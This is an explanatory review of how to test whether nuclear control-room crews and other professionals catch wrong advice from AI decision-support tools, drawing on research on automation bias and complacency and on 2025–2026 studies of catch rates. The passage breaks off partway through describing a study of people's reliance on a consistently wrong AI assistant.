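# Testing whether crews catch wrong advice from AI decision-support tools

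## What a test of crew and AI together has to show

A crew is two or more people with assigned roles who operate a system together, such as the shift in a nuclear control room or the pilots of an airliner. A decision-support tool is software that offers a diagnosis, a warning or a recommendation but leaves the decision to people. Cockpits and hospitals have had such tools for decades. Newer ones use machine learning or large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and engineers now propose using them in nuclear control rooms too. Their designers generally assume that the people in charge will notice when the tool is wrong.

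A simulator can test that assumption. The nuclear industry already uses simulators for integrated system validation, which checks whether trained crews, procedures and equipment together perform well enough for safe operation, and a test of crew and AI can build on that procedure. It would also need to check whether the crew catches the AI tool's mistakes and whether the tool corrects mistakes made by the crew.

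### Where the tool acts

Andreas Bye works at the Halden project, an international research programme in Norway on people and technology in nuclear plants. His paper *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) starts from the control loop, meaning all the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. The loop includes the operators, and Bye lists several places in it where AI might help them. AI could filter alarms during a disturbance, when many tend to arrive at once. It could also diagnose the state of the plant, guide the crew through a procedure, or plan an action.

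The damage a wrong output does depends on where the AI is used. A crew can see a wrong diagnosis and question it, but if a filter drops the one important alarm, the crew has nothing on the screen to reject.

Some prototypes cover several of these jobs at once. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a language model read 31 measurements from a test rig and determined that power was at zero because the control rods were fully inserted, and that no equipment was at fault. It then recommended a recovery in steps of 5%, with a 30-second hold after each. The diagnosis was good, but the test didn't show what operators would have done with a bad one. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which describes an AI agent that supports crews in following procedures, lists long simulator campaigns with working control-room crews among its plans for future work.

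The demands are lighter outside the loop. An engineer who uses a language model to search old incident reports has time to check the answer. But Bye points out that the same tool becomes part of the loop as soon as someone connects it to live advice for operators.

### Errors, complacency and bias

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with such tools. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong directive or warning, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

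Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give aviation examples of commission and omission errors. The commission errors come from a 1992 simulator study of an engine fire, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. A pilot commits an omission error by letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

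People can make these errors through automation complacency or automation bias. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has been reliable. A crew can be complacent all night without making an error if the tool happens to be right. Automation bias means basing a decision on the tool's output instead of looking at the other evidence.

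Complacency and automation bias overlap, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which is close to complacency, people follow the tool without consulting evidence that was easy to reach. In the strong form, they see contrary evidence and follow the tool anyway. A tester who records only the final decision cannot tell which form occurred, and the remedy depends on it. Making a gauge easier to see may help a crew that never looked at it, but it will do little for one that looked and deferred to the software.

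Jovchevski and colleagues' definition also requires contrary evidence to be present. If every instrument reading is consistent with a wrong output, following it is bad luck. A fair test therefore has to leave the crew some way to find out that the output is wrong.

### A leak with two explanations

A leaking steam generator tube in a pressurised water reactor is a convenient example. Hot radioactive water from the core (the primary circuit) flows through the tubes and boils clean water on the other side (the secondary circuit). A single steam generator holds 3,000 to 16,000 tubes, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*. Plants sometimes release the secondary steam to the atmosphere, and a leak could let radioactive material escape with it, so the NRC requires operators to have emergency procedures for leaking and ruptured tubes.

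Small leaks are common enough that the industry has guidelines for them. NRC's *Steam Generator Tube Primary-to-Secondary Leakage* (2023), a guide for inspectors, describes these guidelines, which call for normal monitoring of a leak below 5 gallons a day and increasing attention to a larger one. The plant must begin a prompt, controlled shutdown when the leak through any one steam generator reaches a limit, which is never above 150 gallons a day. Tubes often leak before they burst, though not always, and catching a leak early gives the plant time to shut down first.

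Suppose a plant is running steadily at full power, and a radiation monitor on one steam line shows that leakage has risen gradually from 2 to 8 gallons a day. Technicians recalibrated the monitor that morning. The true cause is a growing crack in a tube, but the recalibration is a plausible wrong explanation because, according to the NRC guide, recalibrating or replacing a monitor can shift the reading at low leak rates.

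The crew can find out whether the cause is a recalibration or a growing leak. A recalibration should shift the reading on one monitor once, whereas a growing leak should produce readings that keep rising on independent instruments. The plant also monitors the gases drawn off the condenser, and chemists can sample the water in the steam generator. NRC staff ask whether two independent monitors have moved in the same direction and by a similar amount.

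The tool now names either the tube leak or the recalibration. Without the tool, the crew would also have chosen one of the two, so there are four possible combinations.

| Tool's output | Crew's own judgement | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: tube leak | Right: tube leak | The crew confirms the leak and monitors it more closely | The crew rejects good advice and loses time |
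| Wrong: recalibration | Right: tube leak | The crew rejects the output and treats the leak as real | The crew drops its correct view and follows the tool |
| Right: tube leak | Wrong: recalibration | The crew takes the advice and changes its mind | The crew holds on to its wrong view |
| Wrong: recalibration | Wrong: recalibration | The crew finds the leak from other evidence | Tool and crew agree, and nobody looks further |

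When the tool and the crew are both right, the tester learns little about whether the crew would catch wrong advice. The crew may have checked the condenser gases, or may have accepted the advice without checking. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* makes the more general point that when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice, the result doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

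The tool may wrongly name the recalibration as the cause when the crew would have suspected a leak. If the crew accepts that explanation, it gives up a correct view and logs a faulty monitor while the crack grows. Medical researchers call such a change from right to wrong a negative consultation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, cites a proposal to measure automation bias by exactly these cases. A crew's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that it recognises and does not act on.

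In the reverse case, the crew has already reached a wrong conclusion and the tool gives correct advice. For example, the shift supervisor remembers that technicians were at the monitor that morning, and the crew blames them for the reading. The tool then identifies a tube leak as the cause. A good crew sends for a sample, while a stubborn one dismisses the tool's answer along with the reading. The correction rate is the share of such cases in which the crew adopts the correct advice. It matters because correcting crew errors is a large part of the reason to install the tool.

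Experienced crews can plausibly be misled in this way. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes simulator studies that compared the performance of real crews with the predictions of human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating how often operators fail. In one scenario, a steam generator tube ruptured at the same moment as a steam line broke, and the radiation indications on the secondary side failed without the crew's knowledge. The steam-line break could explain what the crew saw, and the usual sign of the tube rupture was missing.

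When the tool and the crew both give the recalibration as the cause, each seems to confirm the other. If both are wrong, only something outside their exchange can reveal it, such as a routine chemistry sample or a colleague from the next shift.

To sort runs into these cells, a tester has to know what the crew would have thought without the tool. Laboratory experiments usually ask people for their own answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a sequential design, in which people typically answer, see the AI's advice and may then revise their answer. In a control room, the advice may arrive with the alarm, before anyone has formed a view, so a tester may need crews without the tool for comparison.

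### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A test of crew and AI together has to show what happens in the control room when the tool is wrong. The usual evaluation runs the tool on many cases and counts its correct answers, which for the leak would show only how often it picks the crack over the recalibration. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), which discusses AI for nuclear safety reviewers, replaces the question of whether the AI will make an error with the question "will anyone catch it?" when it does.

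Testing crew and tool together and reporting one score is better, but a little arithmetic shows the trouble. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *q*₁ the crew's accuracy in those cases and *q*₀ its accuracy when the tool is wrong. Then

overall accuracy = *p* × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₀.

If a tool is right 94% of the time and the crew gets 98% of those cases right, overall accuracy is about 98% when the crew catches all of the tool's errors and 92% when it catches none. With a tool that is right 99.9% of the time, that gap shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point. The more accurate the tool, the less overall accuracy depends on whether the crew catches its errors. *q*₁ has the same defect on a smaller scale, because it pools easy cases, in which the crew was already right, with cases in which the crew had to change its mind to agree with the tool.

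In Skitka's experiment, eighty students worked through simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, which failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. The experimenters had told them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

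The averages imply that aided students got fewer than half of those 12 events right, while unaided students got nearly all of them right. The aided students still scored higher overall because they did better on the other 88 events, where the aid was correct. If mistakes on those 12 events would have crashed the aircraft, the aided group would have been more dangerous despite its higher score.

The pattern has also appeared with current AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had online raters judge 3,957 items of the kind that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is safe. In one condition, Google's Gemini model split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The most common answer among three raters was correct 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it, but on the items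 that Gemini got wrong when working alone, the figures were 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. These raters were not a crew, and the comparison between conditions was observational, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a control room.

A test has to measure the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the crew rejects, as well as how often the crew catches errors. A crew that ignored the tool completely would never follow a wrong output, but its false rejection rate would be high.

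### Must the tool always be right?

Bye raises this question about language models that help operators diagnose a plant. Bye also asks whether such a model should explore possible causes or present a final diagnosis, whether operators will trust it even when it fails, and whether they will distrust it when it is right.

On the first, Bye doubts that anyone can trust a language model completely. AI engineers may talk about answers being correct 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but if a crew had to make up the difference alone, it could miss only about one wrong answer in 60,000. No affordable number of simulator runs could demonstrate that, so other safeguards are needed too. Bye suggests designs in which the safety claim rests on conventional backup systems, so that the plant stays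 safe even if the AI is wrong.

A tool that only lists possible causes still needs to be tested with a crew. In the leak example, it would list a cracked tube and a recalibrated monitor and leave the crew to choose. Shi and colleagues tested a similar approach by showing raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. When the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another. A trained crew with instruments to consult might well do better.

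The questions about trust need to separate it from trustworthiness, as Bye does. Engineers who call a system trusted often mean that its answers are good. Bye would call that trustworthiness, which is a capability of the system, whereas trust belongs to the user. An operator may trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right, and Bye calls both miscalibrated trust. In the leak example, the operator would make the first mistake by accepting the tool's recalibration story and the second by dismissing its correct warning of a crack.

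Trust also differs from reliance. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Trust and reliance diverged among the students in Skitka's study, who estimated that the aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their answers to a questionnaire would have suggested that they trusted the aid too little, but they still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives.

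## Why people check a reliable tool less

Divided attention explains the behavior of Skitka's students better than excessive trust does, because they thought the aid was less accurate than it was. People running a plant or flying an aircraft don't have time to look at everything, so when an aid takes over part of the job, they tend to turn their attention to the other parts. Each time the aid is right, checking it seems a little less worthwhile. Its errors are also hard to notice because they are rare.

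Most of the founding experiments date from the 1990s. Participants usually flew simple simulations with aids that did little more than monitor gauges, so their error rates are not estimates for people using today's AI tools. But the simple setups make it easier to see why participants stopped checking the aids.

### Other tasks compete for attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. In four half-hour sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, the share switched between those two levels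 every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability detected roughly 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people using a routine whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. So they could see the failures, but missed many of them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

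This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, though researchers often cite it as evidence that reliability makes people complacent. In one of the steady conditions, the routine missed almost half of the malfunctions, so a good record can't fully explain the complacency. Perhaps people have more reason to check a routine whose reliability keeps changing.

Even the better routine missed a malfunction about every five minutes, whereas a tool good enough for a control room might go months without a serious error. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to that situation by using automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People were more likely to miss the failure when they had other flight tasks to do and when it came late in the session. One failure per person is a crude measure because each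 participant either catches it or doesn't, but a crew with a very reliable tool may also get only one chance to catch a serious error.

The experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 also gave people competing tasks. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that they missed 41% of unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it. Both groups had the same tasks and gauges, so ordinary lapses of vigilance can't explain the gap.

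### A good record makes checking look wasteful

If a tool has been right 200 times in a row, the next check will almost certainly confirm its answer, so skipping it saves time and rarely does harm. Psychologists call the resulting habit learned carelessness. Stein applies the idea to nuclear safety reviewers and warns that an aid with 95% accuracy may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Stein expects the habit to develop over months or years in this kind of work, rather than over the minutes of a laboratory session. This is an inference from other fields, because nuclear regulators have made little large-scale use of such tools.

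Operators who skip checks also miss evidence that might lead them to start checking again. They learn that the tool was wrong only if the consequences show up later, so they can come to believe that its record is better than it is.

Skitka's questionnaire offers some support for the idea that people check less when they expect fewer errors. Students who estimated that the aid had given more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka reports in the summary that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlation means they tended to make more. The students answered after the flights, though, so some may have given high estimates because they had caught more of the errors.

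If people decide how much to check a tool based on its record, they should be worst at catching its first mistake. In the first-failure effect, people are worse at detecting the first error after a long reliable run than at detecting later ones. Before that error, they have not seen the tool fail themselves. Once they notice it, they start checking, because one failure usually changes behaviour more than a run of successes does.

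An average over many errors can therefore overstate how well people would catch the first one. Skitka's students met 12 errors in about 67 minutes of flying, so they had some chance to learn that the aid was fallible before most of the errors occurred. The experimenters had also warned them. A crew whose tool has worked for a year has had no recent reminder that it can be wrong.

Higher reliability can also make a wrong recommendation more damaging. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had people pair friendly units with enemy targets, using aids that were right either 60% or 80% of the time. When an aid that recommended decisions was wrong, people's accuracy fell more with the 80% reliable aids than with the 60% reliable ones.

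### Rare errors are easier to miss

People may also notice less when they do check. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up the search sooner. Psychologists call the higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

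Some of the misses were keypress errors. Someone who has answered "no" dozens of times may press the same key again before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct their answers.

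Both kinds of miss could happen in a control room. An operator might accept a diagnosis out of habit and regret it a second later, or might glance at a trend and look away before noticing that it was still rising. But we shouldn't expect the 30% figure to carry over, because baggage screeners look for objects they can recognize, such as knives, while a crew checking a diagnosis has to notice that a set of readings doesn't fit it.

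The low-prevalence effect compounds the others because it makes each remaining check less likely to catch an error that is present. If an operator checks half of a tool's outputs and catches 70% of the errors in that half, they catch only 35% of all the errors.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots are a better test than students, who may not care much about a simulated gauge. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

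Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Distraction by other tasks is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the students, since a fire warning usually gets a pilot's attention. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so the pilots may have believed they had confirmed the warning. Aviation Today raises another possibility, that pilots who have not been following events closely may suspect they have fallen behind before they suspect the computer is wrong.

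Pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation, and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters tried to create that feeling by holding some pilots accountable, it made no significant difference. Perhaps careful pilots tend to feel more accountable. A fire also requires a quick decision, so the same pilots might have checked more thoroughly if the diagnosis had been a slow leak.

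### How much checking is enough?

Errors like these don't necessarily make a tool a bad bargain. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time before people do better with it than without it. That figure is an average over different tasks, and Skitka's data allow a rough calculation for one of them. Students with the aid were correct on 94.4% of events when it was right and on 47.0% when it was wrong, while unaided students were correct on 83.7% overall. If those rates stayed fixed, the aid would break even at a reliability of

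(83.7 − 47.0) / (94.4 − 47.0) ≈ 77%.

The students would probably have checked a worse aid more carefully, so the true break-even point may be lower. Both break-even points are based on average performance, not on how many of the aid's errors people catch.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed error doesn't prove that someone was complacent. People can't look at everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some events. In their view, before calling an operator complacent, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often than that.

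Skitka's gauge task shows why the objection is strong. A gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student who glanced at the gauges every 17 seconds would have missed about 41% of these events, the same miss rate as the students with the aid. Whether glancing that often was enough depends on how much a missed gauge matters compared with poor steering. The students took part for course credit, and Skitka describes no rewards or penalties that would settle the question.

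In principle the calculation is simple. Checking an output pays when

*e* × *L* > *c*,

where *e* is the probability that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss that a check would avoid if it is, and *c* is the cost of the check.

In the leak example, the tool gives the recalibration as the cause, and an operator can check this by looking at the condenser-gas monitor. To use invented prices, the check costs $10 of the operator's time, and accepting a wrong diagnosis costs $100,000. Assuming the check would reveal the error, it is worth $6,000 on average if the tool is wrong 6% of the time. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it is worth $100, still ten times its cost. The check costs more than it is worth only when the error rate falls below one in 10,000.

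If a wrong diagnosis would cost just $1,000, a check on the tool with the one-in-1,000 error rate would be worth $1, and the operator would be right to skip it. A check can also be harder to justify during a disturbance, when looking at that monitor might take the operator away from something much more urgent.

So Moray and Inagaki are right that infrequent checking can be sensible, but operators rarely know *e*. They can estimate it crudely with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every error rate as equally likely at the start. After *n* correct outputs and no wrong ones, the estimated probability that the next output is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2), which is still 4.5% after 20 correct outputs. With $1,000 at stake, the operator should keep checking until about 100 outputs have proved correct, and with $100,000 at stake, until about 10,000 have. Good test data from the developer could justify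 stopping sooner. But an output counts towards the total only if someone checked it or if an error would have come to light anyway.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) later measured checking directly in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid, and compared the readings the students consulted with those needed to verify each diagnosis. The students generally consulted too few to verify the diagnoses fully. This is better evidence than a missed error because it doesn't depend on whether the aid failed. It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, though, since verifying everything is the best policy only when the stakes justify the time.

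In two of the older studies, checking less is harder to defend as a sensible use of time. Skitka's unaided students missed hardly any of the critical events, yet they reported no more effort than the aided students, and the two groups did not differ significantly in steering. The aided students could apparently have checked the gauges more often with little extra effort or harm to their steering. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine acted on evidence that they themselves called insufficient.

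### What attention explains

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain most of these findings in terms of attention. A heavy workload and a consistent aid draw a person's attention away from the raw data. Because the aid is usually right, neglecting the data usually does no harm, and the person becomes more likely to look elsewhere next time. If the person notices a failure, some of their attention returns to the data.

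On this account, people make omission errors because they aren't looking. They can make commission errors for the same reason, or because they look at a contrary reading without taking it in. In the second case, making the reading larger wouldn't help, and an eye tracker would wrongly record that they had checked it.

The account explains why people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. It also explains why professional pilots are not immune, since expertise doesn't remove the need to divide attention. But it doesn't easily explain some of Skitka's results. If aided students had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better, and they didn't. Reading the aid's messages may have used up the attention they saved, though this is a guess because Skitka didn't measure where the students looked.

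Differences between individuals are also unexplained. Only one of the aided students followed none of the six wrong directives, while 23% followed all six. Students who followed more of them tended to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Off-loading responsibility may have caused their inattention, or they may just have been describing it.

Attention also does not explain why someone would notice contrary evidence and still side with the tool, which Jovchevski and colleagues call the strong form of automation bias. Someone who has seen both the tool's advice and a conflicting gauge may still misjudge how much weight to give each. A later experiment by Skitka suggests that omission and commission errors have partly different causes. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and adding a second person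 reduced neither.

The account predicts that a crew will check a steady, accurate tool less as the months go by, especially when the crew is busy, but it doesn't predict whether the crew will end up checking half of the tool's outputs or one in fifty.

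## How often people catch wrong output from current AI tools

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026 that directly measured how often people catch wrong AI output, people working alone got roughly a fifth to two thirds of cases right when the AI was wrong. In some experiments, they would have done better on those cases without the AI. None of the experiments involved a control-room crew, and the researchers counted successes so differently that an average of their results would mean very little.

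### A tool that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Eighteen were students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, and edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

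The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block of ten to 58.3% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there meant rejecting its advice. By that measure, the physicians caught 58.3% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound on their own before they saw the AI's recommendation. In the last block, they were right only 52.1% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the advice first. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly across the four blocks, so the later sounds were not simply harder. The researchers had expected the independent first judgement to help. They tentatively suggest that the physicians came to question themselves rather than the AI. The physicians' confidence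 in their unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were about as accurate as before.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Some physicians must have rejected several wrong recommendations, one at a time, without realising that the tool had broken down. This matters because hospitals and power plants need staff to report a failing tool as well as work around it.

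The last block is harder to interpret because the researchers also paired the sound from one recording with the picture from another, as an extra clue that something was wrong. They can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. The AI's decline was also much steeper than most real declines would be. Ten wrong answers in a row ought to be easier to notice than one a month, so 58.3% isn't obviously pessimistic.

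### Right answers that people gave up

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool's natural mistakes instead of scripted ones. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

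In 48 of the 736 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and the model then gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of those cases (64.6%). In another 171 decisions, the physician started with a wrong answer and the model gave the right one. The physicians adopted the model's answer at about the same rate, in 110 of those cases (64.3%).

The citations seem to have made a large difference. Each physician rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one citation supported it. This comparison is observational, because the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the sources more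 generously.

Besides the 48 cases above, Chanda and colleagues counted 44 in which the model and the physician's first answer were both wrong, and none of those ended with a correct answer. Across all 92 wrong outputs, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% before they saw the model's answer to 34% afterwards. Their overall accuracy still rose by 12 percentage points, because the model was right in the other 644 decisions.

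In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts sometimes abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong AI predictions. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. The AI was a working detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. Experts switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%).

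That 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start, so it is not the share of wrong advice that the experts followed. Another 29 estimates went from wrong to right. Some of the pathologists' switches may have been ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without the AI. Measured the same way, the dermatologists' figure is lower. They gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%), but in 35% of the decisions where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

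A randomised trial compared readings of lung tissue with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings, and that adopting its error did harm in 12, which is 10% of the wrong outputs and 0.2% of all aided readings. The other 108 do not all count as errors caught, because they include cases where the reader would have been wrong without the AI. Even so, the 10% rate is far better than the dermatologists' result.

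### Checks that couldn't reveal the error

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI that edits the program itself, and they tested the code. The researchers made the agent produce correct code in two tasks, code that failed the automatic checks in two others, and code with a silent defect in the remaining two. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

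The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

In 65 of the 71 failures, the participant did more than run the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. In another four they recognised the problem but couldn't fix it.

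One task asked for a program that added up a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, in the case of the leaking steam generator tube, looking again at the recalibrated radiation monitor is a check, but the operator needs an independent reading to tell whether the leak is real.

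The participants usually didn't realize they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A tester may therefore learn more by watching what a crew looks up than by asking whether it is sure of its diagnosis.

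After the first three tasks, the participants saw how their programs had really performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain, because no comparison group did both rounds without seeing its results.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but a single success afterwards may be enough to undo this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

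### Help that lowers the catch rate

Wrong advice made people less accurate in the studies of dermatologists and heart sounds, and wrong help from Gemini did the same to Shi and colleagues' 416 online raters. Shi and colleagues also tested a list of candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, and it had the same effect. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' most common answer was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the raters did 7.3 percentage points better on the items that Sonnet got right.

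The comparison is observational, and the way the researchers sorted the items is another weakness. They tested Sonnet separately to decide which items it got wrong, so a rater may sometimes have seen advice that differed from the answer used to sort the item. On two of the eight sets of tasks, the separately tested model could search the web and the assistant could not. One of these was a set of factual questions on which the list of candidates lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. Part of the overall result may therefore be due more to a weak assistant than to raters deferring too much.

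The raters were much better at some tasks. They recognised unsafe plans proposed for an AI agent 89.7% of the time unaided and 81.2% of the time with the list. These figures are not comparable with the 20.6%, because they cover all the unsafe plans in that set, whether or not Sonnet had judged them correctly. But the raters again did worse with the list, on a task that most people could do well without help.

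### Learning that the tool is wrong

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people who keep seeing a tool's mistakes learn to discount its advice. They ran two experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease, and saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless.

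In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On average, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

The doctors' treatment choices made the labels look more accurate than they were. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To notice this, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

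The second experiment removed that difficulty by using a drug that had no effect, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. This suggests that they trusted the AI's labels and also thought the drug worked.

The doctors knew only what the experiment told them about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may therefore have been reasonable. A dermatologist or a reactor operator has years of knowledge that could help them spot a wrong label. The experiments also measured how far the labels shifted treatment and belief, not whether each doctor recognized that the labels were wrong, so they don't provide a catch rate.

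Feedback worked much better in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered hard two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for one of the answers. For some people the assistant argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong one every time. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on the assistant.

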